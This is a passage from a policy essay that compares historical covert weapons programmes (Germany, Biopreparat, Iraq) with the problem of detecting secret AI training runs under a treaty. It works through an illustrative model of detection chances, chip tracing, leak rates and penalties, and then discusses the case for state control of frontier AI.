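Few engineers will risk their families to report a state project, so a treaty also needs ways of catching violations that do not depend on whistleblowers. Between the 1920s and the 1990s, Germany, the Soviet Union and Iraq all did forbidden weapons work behind civilian or corporate fronts. Outsiders took four to sixteen years to discover each program.

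### Germany's work abroad

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and barred the country from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Krupp, its biggest arms maker, could produce very few weapons and export none. In a company document published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Krupp wrote that its gun designers and workshops were "at the peak of their efficiency" when the armistice came.

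Krupp moved the work abroad. The Swedish company Bofors made existing and new Krupp designs, and Krupp soon bought a minority stake in it, according to Wynia's Week's *Hoe het Duitse Krupp de defensie van Nederlands-Indië in zijn greep had*. From 1922, Krupp also sent engineers, eventually about 40, to a submarine design office in the Netherlands, according to War History Online. The German navy secretly helped fund the office, which designed boats for countries including Finland, Spain and Turkey. The Treaty of Versailles banned building or acquiring submarines in Germany but did not clearly stop a Dutch company from designing them.

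The German army trained and tested weapons in Soviet Russia, where Allied inspectors could not go. From the mid-1920s it ran a flying school at Lipetsk, and later a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. In return, the Soviet army got German training and technology.

The aircraft maker Junkers helped to expose the work in Russia. It had built a factory near Moscow at the German army's request, lost heavily on it and quarrelled with the army over compensation. In 1926 it sent members of parliament a memorandum on the dispute. That December the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the secret cooperation, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament. The government fell the next day. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors at the end of January, as they had just agreed to do, and the flying school stayed open until 1933.

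In 1927 a Berlin newspaper exposed the navy's secret budget while looking into the finances of a failing film company. It discovered that a naval captain, Walter Lohmann, had put money from the budget into the company. The same fund was paying for forbidden rearmament. The defence minister resigned, but the government passed most of the affair off as a bad investment. Two years later, prosecutors pursued Ossietzky's magazine for describing the secret air force.

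No foreign government punished any of this. Britain and France had signed the Locarno agreements with Germany in 1925 and wanted the new relationship to last. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned its first one eleven days later because it had prepared the parts in advance. In 1937 the navy's high command printed a secret history called *The Fight of the Navy against Versailles*, which the Nuremberg Trials Project lists among the trial evidence. Germany also cheated on its later naval agreement with Britain by falsifying the displacement of its largest warships by 20 percent, according to the Nuremberg judgment on the history site PHDN.

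The German government therefore faced a high chance of exposure but almost no penalty from other countries once it was exposed. For a treaty assessor, the German case is a failure of enforcement more than of detection.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The next year it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian body for developing medicines and vaccines. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes it as a state drug agency whose main job was making weapons. Biopreparat was part of a larger system that, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, included five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, some of them in the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Estimates of the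 whole workforce run as high as 65,000.

The program stayed secret despite involving so many people partly because many of them did not know what it was for. In 1974 the defence ministry offered the biochemist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists to recruit. He thought he was building a centre for basic research, and according to The Guardian (2001) he learned its real purpose only once it was running. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection.

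An accident gave the first strong hint of the wider program. In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, which did not belong to Biopreparat, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 64 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Washington demanded an explanation in 1980 but never lodged a formal complaint under the convention. The convention had no inspectors, and complaints went to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Some Western scientists found the meat story plausible for years. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. An American-led team then examined evidence that foreigners had been unable to reach for 13 years and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

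Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. His account showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Western governments had suspected a program for a decade, so the main thing he revealed was its scale. Alibek brought a senior manager's knowledge of the program when he left for the United States in 1992.

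Margaret Thatcher and George H.W. Bush quietly pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to open the sites, according to the blog CounterVortex. They kept Pasechnik's information secret, mainly because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and arms reductions. British and American experts toured four sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied everything. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years over access to Russian military laboratories. No one imposed sanctions for the violation. The United States later treated Pakistan similarly over Khan, again because it needed the violator's help with something more urgent.

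### Iraq's nuclear program

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret, partly at Tuwaitha. Inspectors knew not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Their job was to check the material Iraq had declared. The agency could have called for a special inspection elsewhere but never did, and no other government gave it evidence that would have justified one.

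Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraq's nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraq's cover name for the weapons effort was Petrochemical-3.

The Iraqis had planned their purchases to avoid notice. Their main enrichment method separated uranium isotopes with giant magnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the 1940s, Western experts no longer took it seriously, and export controls did not cover the equipment. The magnets needed iron cores several metres across, so Iraq ordered them from a European foundry in a crude shape that did not reveal their purpose and finished them at home. Iraq rejected another method partly because buying the equipment would have attracted attention.

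Iraq's purchases for a different method, centrifuges, were more obvious. They included aluminium tubing for 2,500 machines, 240,000 magnet spacers, and machine tools with fittings made specifically for centrifuge parts. Davis and Kay quote a UN inspection report which concluded that some manufacturers may not have known Iraq was the final customer, but that the middlemen certainly did. The sales records were spread across different companies and countries, and nobody put them together. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, argues that wider declarations from Iraq, public sources and tips from other states would together have revealed its intentions before it invaded Kuwait in 1990 (Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*). That seems plausible, though the pattern in such purchases is easier to see in hindsight.

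The program came to light only because Iraq lost a war, after which the cease-fire resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the first team noticed an enormous electricity supply that did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. During that visit an Iraqi who said he was an electrical engineer fled the country and described the magnet project. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs that they had buried near Tuwaitha.

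On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military camp where Iraq had moved the equipment. Guards refused to let them in, but some of the inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove round the camp and photographed the convoy, although Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work. It denied trying to design a bomb until inspectors seized documents in Baghdad in September. Guards then held the inspectors in a car park for four days. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a weapon.

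Inspectors then supervised the destruction of the main plants. In response to the failure, the IAEA adopted a protocol in 1997 that lets it ask for much more information and visit more places in countries that accept the protocol.

### Iraq's biological program

The biological program took longer to uncover, even though inspectors were already in the country. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, so its clear violation was of the cease-fire resolution, which required it to declare and give up such weapons. Iraq told the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which handled everything except nuclear weapons, that ten people had done some basic research between 1986 and 1990.

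UNSCOM tested that account against Iraq's imports. In 1988 a state purchasing agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, which by Iraq's own figures used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for five years at most. The shipments also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals buy the medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly after opening.

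Inspectors found 22 tonnes of growth media still in storage. Iraq claimed that the other 17 had gone to hospitals and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them. These details come from UNSCOM's April 1995 report (UN Security Council, *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*, 1995). Iraq also called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM learned of further orders in 1989 and 1990. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the total imported before 1991 at 42 tonnes.

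The main production site, Al Hakam, had a weak cover story too. Iraq said the plant made protein for animal feed, but the design included air filters suited to work with infectious agents, and no foreign contractor had ever seen the plant. Iraq had falsified the certificate for one of its fermenters, naming a different site and organization as the user.

UNSCOM reviewed all this evidence in autumn 1994 and confronted Iraq in February 1995, according to the British Iraq Inquiry. By March at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions, but the import figures persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major program (*Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*). On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that the program had been offensive, though it denied putting any agent into weapons.

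On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq expected him to talk, so it admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. It also led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm, where it said he had hidden them. The papers showed that Iraq's intelligence service had secretly bought equipment for the nuclear program. Iraqi officials denied this until the IAEA produced copies, the agency told the UN Security Council (1997).

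Kamel often gets the credit for exposing the biological program, but UNSCOM disputed that. In December 1995 it told the UN Security Council (1995) that the new disclosures had confirmed what its own analysis had led it to believe for some time. UNSCOM had an interest in making its methods look good, but its final report, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. Both accounts are probably right. The import records proved that a program existed and forced the July admission, but they could not show how many bombs and missiles Iraq had filled. Those facts came out only after Kamel left, mostly from officials who feared what he would say.

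Kamel also told inspectors in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. American investigators reached much the same conclusion after the 2003 invasion. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days.

Iraq faced far harsher consequences than Germany or the Soviet Union. Inspectors destroyed its factories, and the sanctions lasted until 2003. But the Security Council had imposed those sanctions because Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Iraq lacked the power to refuse inspections after losing the war. A treaty partner that had not just lost a war would face much milder consequences.

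### The four programs compared

| | Germany | Soviet biological program | Iraq, nuclear | Iraq, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Army and navy, with Krupp and Junkers | Defence ministry and Biopreparat | Atomic energy commission and industry ministry | Military industry |
| Front | Dutch design office, Swedish arms maker, bases in Russia | Drug agency and civilian institutes | Inspected research centre; "Petrochemical-3" | Animal feed plant; hospital supplies |
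| People involved | No reliable count; about 40 Krupp engineers in the Netherlands | Up to 65,000, many unaware of the purpose | About 27,000 | Unknown; Iraq first declared 10 |
| Duration | 1922 to 1935 | 1973 to 1992, officially | 1982 to 1991 | 1985 to 1991, hidden until 1995 |
| What exposed it | A company's dispute with the army, then the press | Defectors, after an accident raised suspicion | Inspections after a war, a defector, photographs | Import records, then Kamel's flight |
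| Time to exposure | 4 years | 16 years | 9 years | 10 years, the last 4 with inspectors present |
| Foreign penalty | None | Private pressure and site visits | Destruction of plants; sanctions | Destruction of plants; sanctions prolonged |

The start dates are debatable. Iraq had an earlier biological institute from 1974 to 1979, for example, and counting from then would double the time to exposure.

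The decisive facts came more often from people who had left the country, or from a company that had fallen out with the army, than from surveillance technology. In 1991, aerial photographs became useful only after inspectors on the ground had alarmed Iraq into moving its equipment. An inspection followed by close observation may therefore reveal more than either would alone. The treaty inspections at Tuwaitha in the 1980s found nothing because Iraq kept the forbidden work out of the buildings that inspectors were allowed to see. Iraq might well have failed to hide the work if it had used declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned to rush a bomb using reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring, which the IAEA later judged would have been easy to detect. Air raids in early 1991 stopped the plan before Iraq could complete it.

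### From growth medium to chips

Of the evidence used to find earlier weapons programs, import records have the closest counterpart in AI. UNSCOM added up what Iraq had bought, subtracted what it could find or explain, and asked Iraq about the rest. A treaty body could do the same with AI chips by comparing sales with the chips it can count in declared data centres. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches such a system, in which inspectors would look for chips going to undeclared sites and for tampering with chips at known ones.

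Chips are in some ways easier to track than growth medium. Bacteria consume the medium, so Iraq could claim that its missing 17 tonnes no longer existed, whereas a chip lasts for years and an inspector can ask to see it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Deciding what looks suspicious is harder. No Iraqi hospital needed 39 tonnes of growth medium, but an American or Chinese cloud company can have legitimate commercial reasons to buy 100,000 chips. A few thousand missing chips would stand out in a country that owns 20,000 but might be mistaken for accounting errors in one that owns millions. Governments have already lost track of some exported chips.

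The method also relied on foreign suppliers, who told UNSCOM what they had sold. A government that makes its own chips leaves no record of importing them, and China is trying to make its own. Tucker (1996) describes how UN inspectors in Iraq looked for chokepoints, the items without which a program could not restart. For chips, the chokepoint may be further up the supply chain, in the machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these commercially.

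The Tarmiya plant had its own 175-megawatt substation, about enough to power a large AI data centre, but it drew attention only once inspectors were on site. Thousands of ordinary buildings now use a lot of power for computing, so inspectors can use power consumption to decide where to look but not to determine what is running there. The nearest parallel to the Sverdlovsk accident would be a secret model that attacked outside systems. As in 1979, the government could invent a harmless explanation and withhold the logs.

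Slow detection is a bigger problem than the weakness of any single channel. Iraq bought the growth medium in 1988, and UNSCOM finished its calculations in late 1994. A training run lasts months, and the state keeps the model afterwards, so inspectors would have to detect the program during the years when the state is buying chips and building a data centre. That would require someone to collect sales records as the sales happen. Iraq's suppliers had the records all along, but nobody had the authority to ask for them until Iraq lost the Gulf War.

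### The programs nobody found

These four cases make detection look easier than it is, because only exposed programs can appear in the table. Historians also know much of what they do about these programs because the states that ran them were defeated or collapsed. Allied prosecutors read the German navy's files after 1945, inspectors entered Iraq after 1991, and Yeltsin had little reason to protect the secrets of a state that no longer existed. A government that stays in power and at peace reveals much less. South Korea, a friendly country under regular inspection, did not acknowledge its 1982 plutonium experiment until 2004.

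The historical record is also biased toward detection failures, because people remember the spectacular ones, and a program that a foreign agency stopped in its first year may never have become public. Inspection has improved since Iraq. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control, although states made only a few known attempts at serious violations under them. Other violations may have gone undetected, which limits how much reassurance an assessor can take from this finding.

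Better detection can also produce false accusations. After inspectors left Iraq in 1998, foreign governments relied on satellite images, attempted purchases and defectors' stories, and some of them concluded that the nuclear program had restarted. Baute notes that the images and purchase data could not settle the question, and that anyone could embellish or invent a defector's report. In March 2003 the IAEA, with inspectors back in the country, told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival. It was right, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

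The four programs were exposed after just under ten years on average. The average for all secret programs is almost certainly longer, because this figure leaves out any that are still hidden.

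## Estimating how much deterrence is lost

A government considering an AI treaty has to judge how likely it is to catch a partner who cheats and how much that partner would then suffer. Nobody has the data to calculate either. A worked example with invented inputs can still show roughly how far deterrence falls when a state takes over AI development from companies, and which inputs most affect the result.

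### The chance of detection in one year

Suppose a private developer with 500 insiders trains a model above a treaty's cap, and a state project with 500 insiders does the same. If the detection channels are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes no other failure more likely, the chance that they all miss the run is the product of their separate chances of missing it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × …

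Here a, b and c are the chances that each channel exposes the run within a year. The second and last rows of the table are calculated, and all the other values are assumptions.

| Channel | Private developer | State project |
|---|---|---|
| Each insider reports (assumed) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| At least one of 500 insiders reports | 39% | 5% |
| Domestic regulator (assumed) | 30% | 0 |
| Auditors (assumed) | 10% | 0 |
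| Chip records (assumed) | 25% | 10% |
| Foreign intelligence (assumed) | 20% | 20% |
| At least one channel exposes the run | 77% | 32% |

The insider row applies the same rule to 500 people instead of the channels, so the company's figure is 1 − 0.999^500. The chance that every channel misses is 0.61 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80, or about 0.23, for the company and 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68, for the state project.

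The tenfold cut in each insider's chance of reporting reflects vetting, secrecy law and the threat of prison. The entries for the regulator and auditors drop to zero because they answer to the government that ordered the run or are denied access. Chip records keep some value because foreign suppliers have their own copies. The 20 percent for foreign intelligence is probably the most debatable entry, because states guard secrets better than companies do, but foreign agencies also watch rival states more closely than they watch firms.

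If the state project runs for three years and has a separate chance of being detected each year, the total chance of detection reaches 68 percent, but by the third year the model may already have been in use for two years.

Doubling foreign intelligence's chance of detecting a violation to 40 percent raises the state project's overall yearly chance of detection to 49 percent. The overall chance would be 56 percent if the project's staff reported violations as readily as a company's, but nobody has a convincing way to achieve that. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation, and the example supports that priority.

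Some critics of AI treaties would say that the first column describes America and the second describes China. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that China favours AI arms control because the rule of law would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. This asymmetry holds as long as American labs stay private. It shrinks if Washington orders a training run itself, because the American project then belongs in the second column too. American courts and reporters would still make that project easier to expose than a Chinese one.

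### When one weakness defeats several channels

Multiplying each detection channel's chance of missing a violation gives the wrong overall chance if whatever defeats one channel also defeats the others. A government that makes its own chips, builds underground and picks loyal staff weakens three channels at once.

Suppose half of all state projects hide so well that no channel can find them, while the other half are careless enough to double each channel's chance of finding them. Each channel's average chance is the same as before. The combined yearly chance of detection falls only from 32 to 28 percent, but the three-year chance falls from 68 to 46 percent, because more years of looking never reveal the well-hidden half. Long-run figures are therefore less trustworthy than yearly ones.

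The company's figure falls less. Its regulator and auditors may both rely on documents that the company wrote, so false documents would mislead both. But even dropping the auditors lowers the figure only from 77 percent to about 75.

Channels can also strengthen one another, as inspections and aerial photographs did in Iraq, but the formula leaves this out. For instance, an agency can use a gap in chip sales to decide where to point a satellite.

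### How often insiders leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often people reveal secrets, using three American scandals that insiders exposed. Grimes, a physicist, assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For N people keeping a secret for t years, that gives a minimum leak rate per person per year of

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N)

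The lowest rate comes from PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Based on 30,000 staff over six years, p is 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives almost the same rate. The highest rate comes from the FBI's unreliable forensic tests. Based on 500 staff over six years, it is 2.45 in 10,000, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

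For 500 insiders, the lowest rate gives a 0.2 percent chance of a leak each year and the highest about 12 percent. The 5 percent assumed for the state project lies between them. Replacing it with the lowest or highest figure changes the state project's total only to 28 or 36 percent.

All three scandals happened in government bodies, so they are not direct evidence about companies. The 0.1 percent assumed for each of the company's insiders is four times Grimes's highest rate and may be too high. If company staff leaked no more often than Grimes's officials, the company's total would be between 62 and 67 percent instead of 77.

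Grimes chose the lowest leak rate, which makes secrets look easier to keep, and counted every NSA employee although far fewer knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be about 1.2 in 10,000, close to the one assumed for the state project. But the sample leaves out secrets that never came out, which pushes the estimate up. Grimes concedes this but thinks the high headcounts lower the estimate by more. The scandals also happened in a democracy with a free press. Even there, the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them for years, so an insider's report does not always lead to exposure.

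A harsher test is the Soviet biological weapons program, which included Biopreparat and had up to 65,000 staff. It ran for 16 years before a defector revealed its scale. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, that many people should have produced about four leaks in that time. At the rate assumed for the state project, they should have produced six or seven a year. One defection in 16 years fits a rate of about one in a million per person per year if everyone knew the secret, or one in 10,000 if only about 625 people did. The actual rate is probably somewhere between the two, since many of the staff didn't know the program's purpose.

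The 5 percent is therefore probably too high for a closed dictatorship. Setting it to zero lowers the state project's total to 28 percent, so the error has little effect on the estimate. Grimes (2021) reused the same rate in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* and treated leaks as independent events. But frightened colleagues may all stay silent together, which would make the real chance of a leak even lower.

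### Chips that nobody can trace

The chip-record figures can be compared with recent counts of the world's AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns these chips from company accounts, analysts' research and press reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data and reports that 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

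That million is a very rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since a state would have to collect every untraced chip in one place to reach it. The figure is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the "other" owners' holdings by about a million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip) because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. That error was about as large as the untraced stock itself. The world's AI computing power also tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, so any such count is soon out of date.

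A more useful limit is the size of site that satellites can detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of that size if nobody tried to hide them. A site a tenth as big uses the same cooling units as a hotel or a supermarket. The threshold rests on one study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

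If a government does hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total compute, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would be less than 4 percent of either total, so poor records could easily hide it.

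The importance of a hidden cluster depends on the treaty's cap on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals, the strictest of which bans training runs above 10^24 operations and the loosest those above 10^27. Assuming that each H100-equivalent does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its peak, a cluster of 10,000 would pass the strict cap in under three days but need more than six years to reach the loose one. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the loose cap in about eight months. A strict cap is therefore much easier to break in secret, unless the treaty also controls small clusters.

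Smuggling gives some idea of how often chip records expose a violation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate assumes that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of such diversion, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives little support to the matching 25 percent assumed for the private developer, because Epoch AI's figure is itself a guess, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and covers everything detected so far, not one year's detections.

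Records can expose shipments that the people involved wanted to hide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The analysis appeared in September 2026, after the servers had moved, and it depended on China publishing honest import figures. A government hiding its own project could falsify those figures, which is why the example gives chip records only 10 percent for the state.

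Even 10 percent may be too high for a compelled firm, because it could do the forbidden run in its own data centre, on chips that everyone has already counted. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can learn the broad shape of a rival's computing and power investments on their own, but cannot reliably learn what the machines compute. Without chip records, the state project's yearly chance of detection falls to 24 percent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges covert AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips and otherwise leaves little physical trace.

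### What an order does to a company's incentives

Suppose a company would gain $3 billion from a forbidden training run but lose $10 billion if caught, through fines, a closed data centre and lost customers. With a 77 percent chance of detection, its expected penalty is $7.7 billion, which is more than the gain, so it keeps to the treaty.

Now the company's government orders the run, pays for it and shields the company from liability. Assume that $4 billion of the $10 billion came from foreign regulators and customers, whom the shield does not bind. The state project has a 32 percent chance of incurring these losses, so the expected penalty for obeying the order is about $1.3 billion. Assume also that the government is certain to punish refusal, through lost contracts and other retaliation that would cost the company $2 billion, which makes breaking the treaty cheaper than refusing the order.

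The reversal depends on the amounts. If the company stood to lose more than about $6 billion abroad, it would do better to refuse. It would also refuse if it faced only the small fines in the Defense Production Act, so its decision depends on how much else the government can do to it. Executives could go to prison under the treaty's domestic law for approving the run, or under the order for refusing it.

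### What other governments can do to the state

Detection deters violations only if somebody responds to them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, but for a state project the response is arguably the weaker part of deterrence.

We assume that a company caught breaking the treaty has an 80 percent chance of suffering the $10 billion penalty, while a state has a 25 percent chance of suffering any serious penalty. The state's chance is lower because it may be unclear whether the state was responsible for the training run, and because allies who need its help may be reluctant to punish it. Even 25 percent may be too high. Of Germany, the Soviet Union, Pakistan and Iraq, only Iraq was punished severely for its secret weapons work, and it had just lost a war.

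The company's expected penalty is then $6.2 billion (0.77 × 0.8 × $10 billion). The response would have to cost the state about $78 billion for it to face the same expected penalty. If states were as likely as companies to be punished once caught, about $24 billion would be enough. On these assumptions, weak responses reduce deterrence more than weak detection does. A state may also expect to gain far more than $3 billion from a forbidden model, in which case even a $78 billion penalty might not deter it.

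Sanctions against a state also hurt the countries that impose them, and they mostly harm the state's citizens, not the officials who approved the training run. A sanction already in force is also no longer much of a threat. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips whether or not China breaks a treaty, so it would have to offer to lift those restrictions before it could threaten to restore them.

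A country can respond to a violation with a forbidden training run of its own. This requires no court and little proof, and it removes much of what the violator hoped to gain. The threat works best for a country that can catch up quickly. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the United States could probably match a Chinese violation faster than China could match an American one. The threat therefore deters China more than it deters the United States. A false alarm could also trigger a forbidden run.

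In theory, the largest penalty for a violation is the collapse of the treaty. A violator that values its rivals' restraint would lose that restraint, but so would every member that complied, and they may prefer to overlook one violation. The threat of collapse is weakest against governments that already expect the treaty to fail, which are also the most likely to cheat.

Sabotage, by a cyberattack or a strike on a data centre or its power supply, could stop a training run before it produces anything. But the attacker has to find the site, which is difficult if the cluster is hidden, and act within the months that training takes, because the state can copy a finished model to other sites. Between nuclear powers, an open attack also risks a war that might be worse than the violation. A secret attack is less likely to start a war but does little to deter other governments from cheating. Sabotage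 may also lead a state to continue its work in secret, as Iraq's secret enrichment program followed Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981.

### What survives different inputs

The next table changes the inputs for both projects together, except in the last row. In that row, the company has no working regulator or auditors, which are channels the state project never had.

| Change in the assumptions | Private developer | State project |
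|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 77% | 32% |
| Every input halved | 50% | 17% |
| Every input doubled | 96% | 57% |
| Foreign intelligence at 5% | 73% | 19% |
| Foreign intelligence at 40% | 83% | 49% |
| Grimes's lowest leak rate | 62% | 28% |
| Grimes's highest leak rate | 67% | 36% |
| Grimes's lowest leak rate, no regulator or auditors | 40% | 28% |

The state project is harder to detect in every row of the table. To close the original gap through foreign intelligence alone, agencies would need to expose 73 percent of state projects every year, far beyond anything in the historical record. It is also fairly safe to conclude that the state project's total depends more on foreign intelligence than on its own staff.

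The sizes of the gaps are much less certain. In the original example a company is 2.4 times as likely to be caught as a state, but in the last row it is only 1.4 times as likely. That row is perhaps closest to conditions in December 2026, when no regulator enforces a cap on training and there is no evidence that lab staff would report a hidden run more readily than NSA staff revealed PRISM. State direction would then reduce the chance of detection only modestly, and most of the lost deterrence would come from the weaker penalties. The $78 billion is the least reliable number because it depends on a guess about how governments would respond.

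Even with better data, a government would have to judge whether 32 percent is enough. In the talks before the 1963 nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections to allow each year. According to War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a seismologist, and both were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

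## The case that state control would strengthen a treaty

A state project is hard to catch if its government intends to cheat, but most governments that sign a treaty probably intend to keep it, at least at first. Their main problem is stopping their own companies from violating the treaty. A government that runs all frontier AI development itself only has to restrain its own staff.

### Proposals for state control

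Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known proposal in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expects American officials to realise suddenly that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is close. He thinks the government will then take charge and the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Washington might not need to own the labs. It could use the Defense Production Act to take the computing power that large training runs need, which would effectively ban everyone else from doing them.

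Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would rather share the project with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, friendly democracies and the leading companies jointly pay for the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. He bases this on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft for a group of allied governments that share the cost. Using his own judgment, he ranks this option against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best score.

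| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tested before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The calls for public ownership in 2026 had more to do with wealth and private power. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account, the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Altman told Sanders that he liked public ownership but not at 50 percent, according to Associated Press' *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are All Talking About Public* (2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that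 in August the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in The Guardian that Washington should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors gave up on them. Ackerman demanded nationalization more bluntly in October.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and that governments will gain influence gradually through stakes, contracts and vetoes. But a government with the powers Sanders wants could also stop a company from breaking a treaty.

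### One party to hold responsible

A government that can block a company's decisions cannot easily claim it was powerless to stop a forbidden training run. Aschenbrenner wants to go further and put superintelligence under a government chain of command, because he thinks no start-up should be in charge of it.

Full nationalization would also make it much easier to attribute violations to the state, since a ministry's own lab acts for the state whether or not the minister knew. For example, the IAEA could hold South Korea responsible for its undeclared uranium without finding out who in the government had known.

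Enforcement could also be faster. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts for most of 2026, and a private lab ordered to halt a training run could also sue, perhaps finishing the run before a judge ruled. A minister could dismiss the head of a state lab on the day the order was issued.

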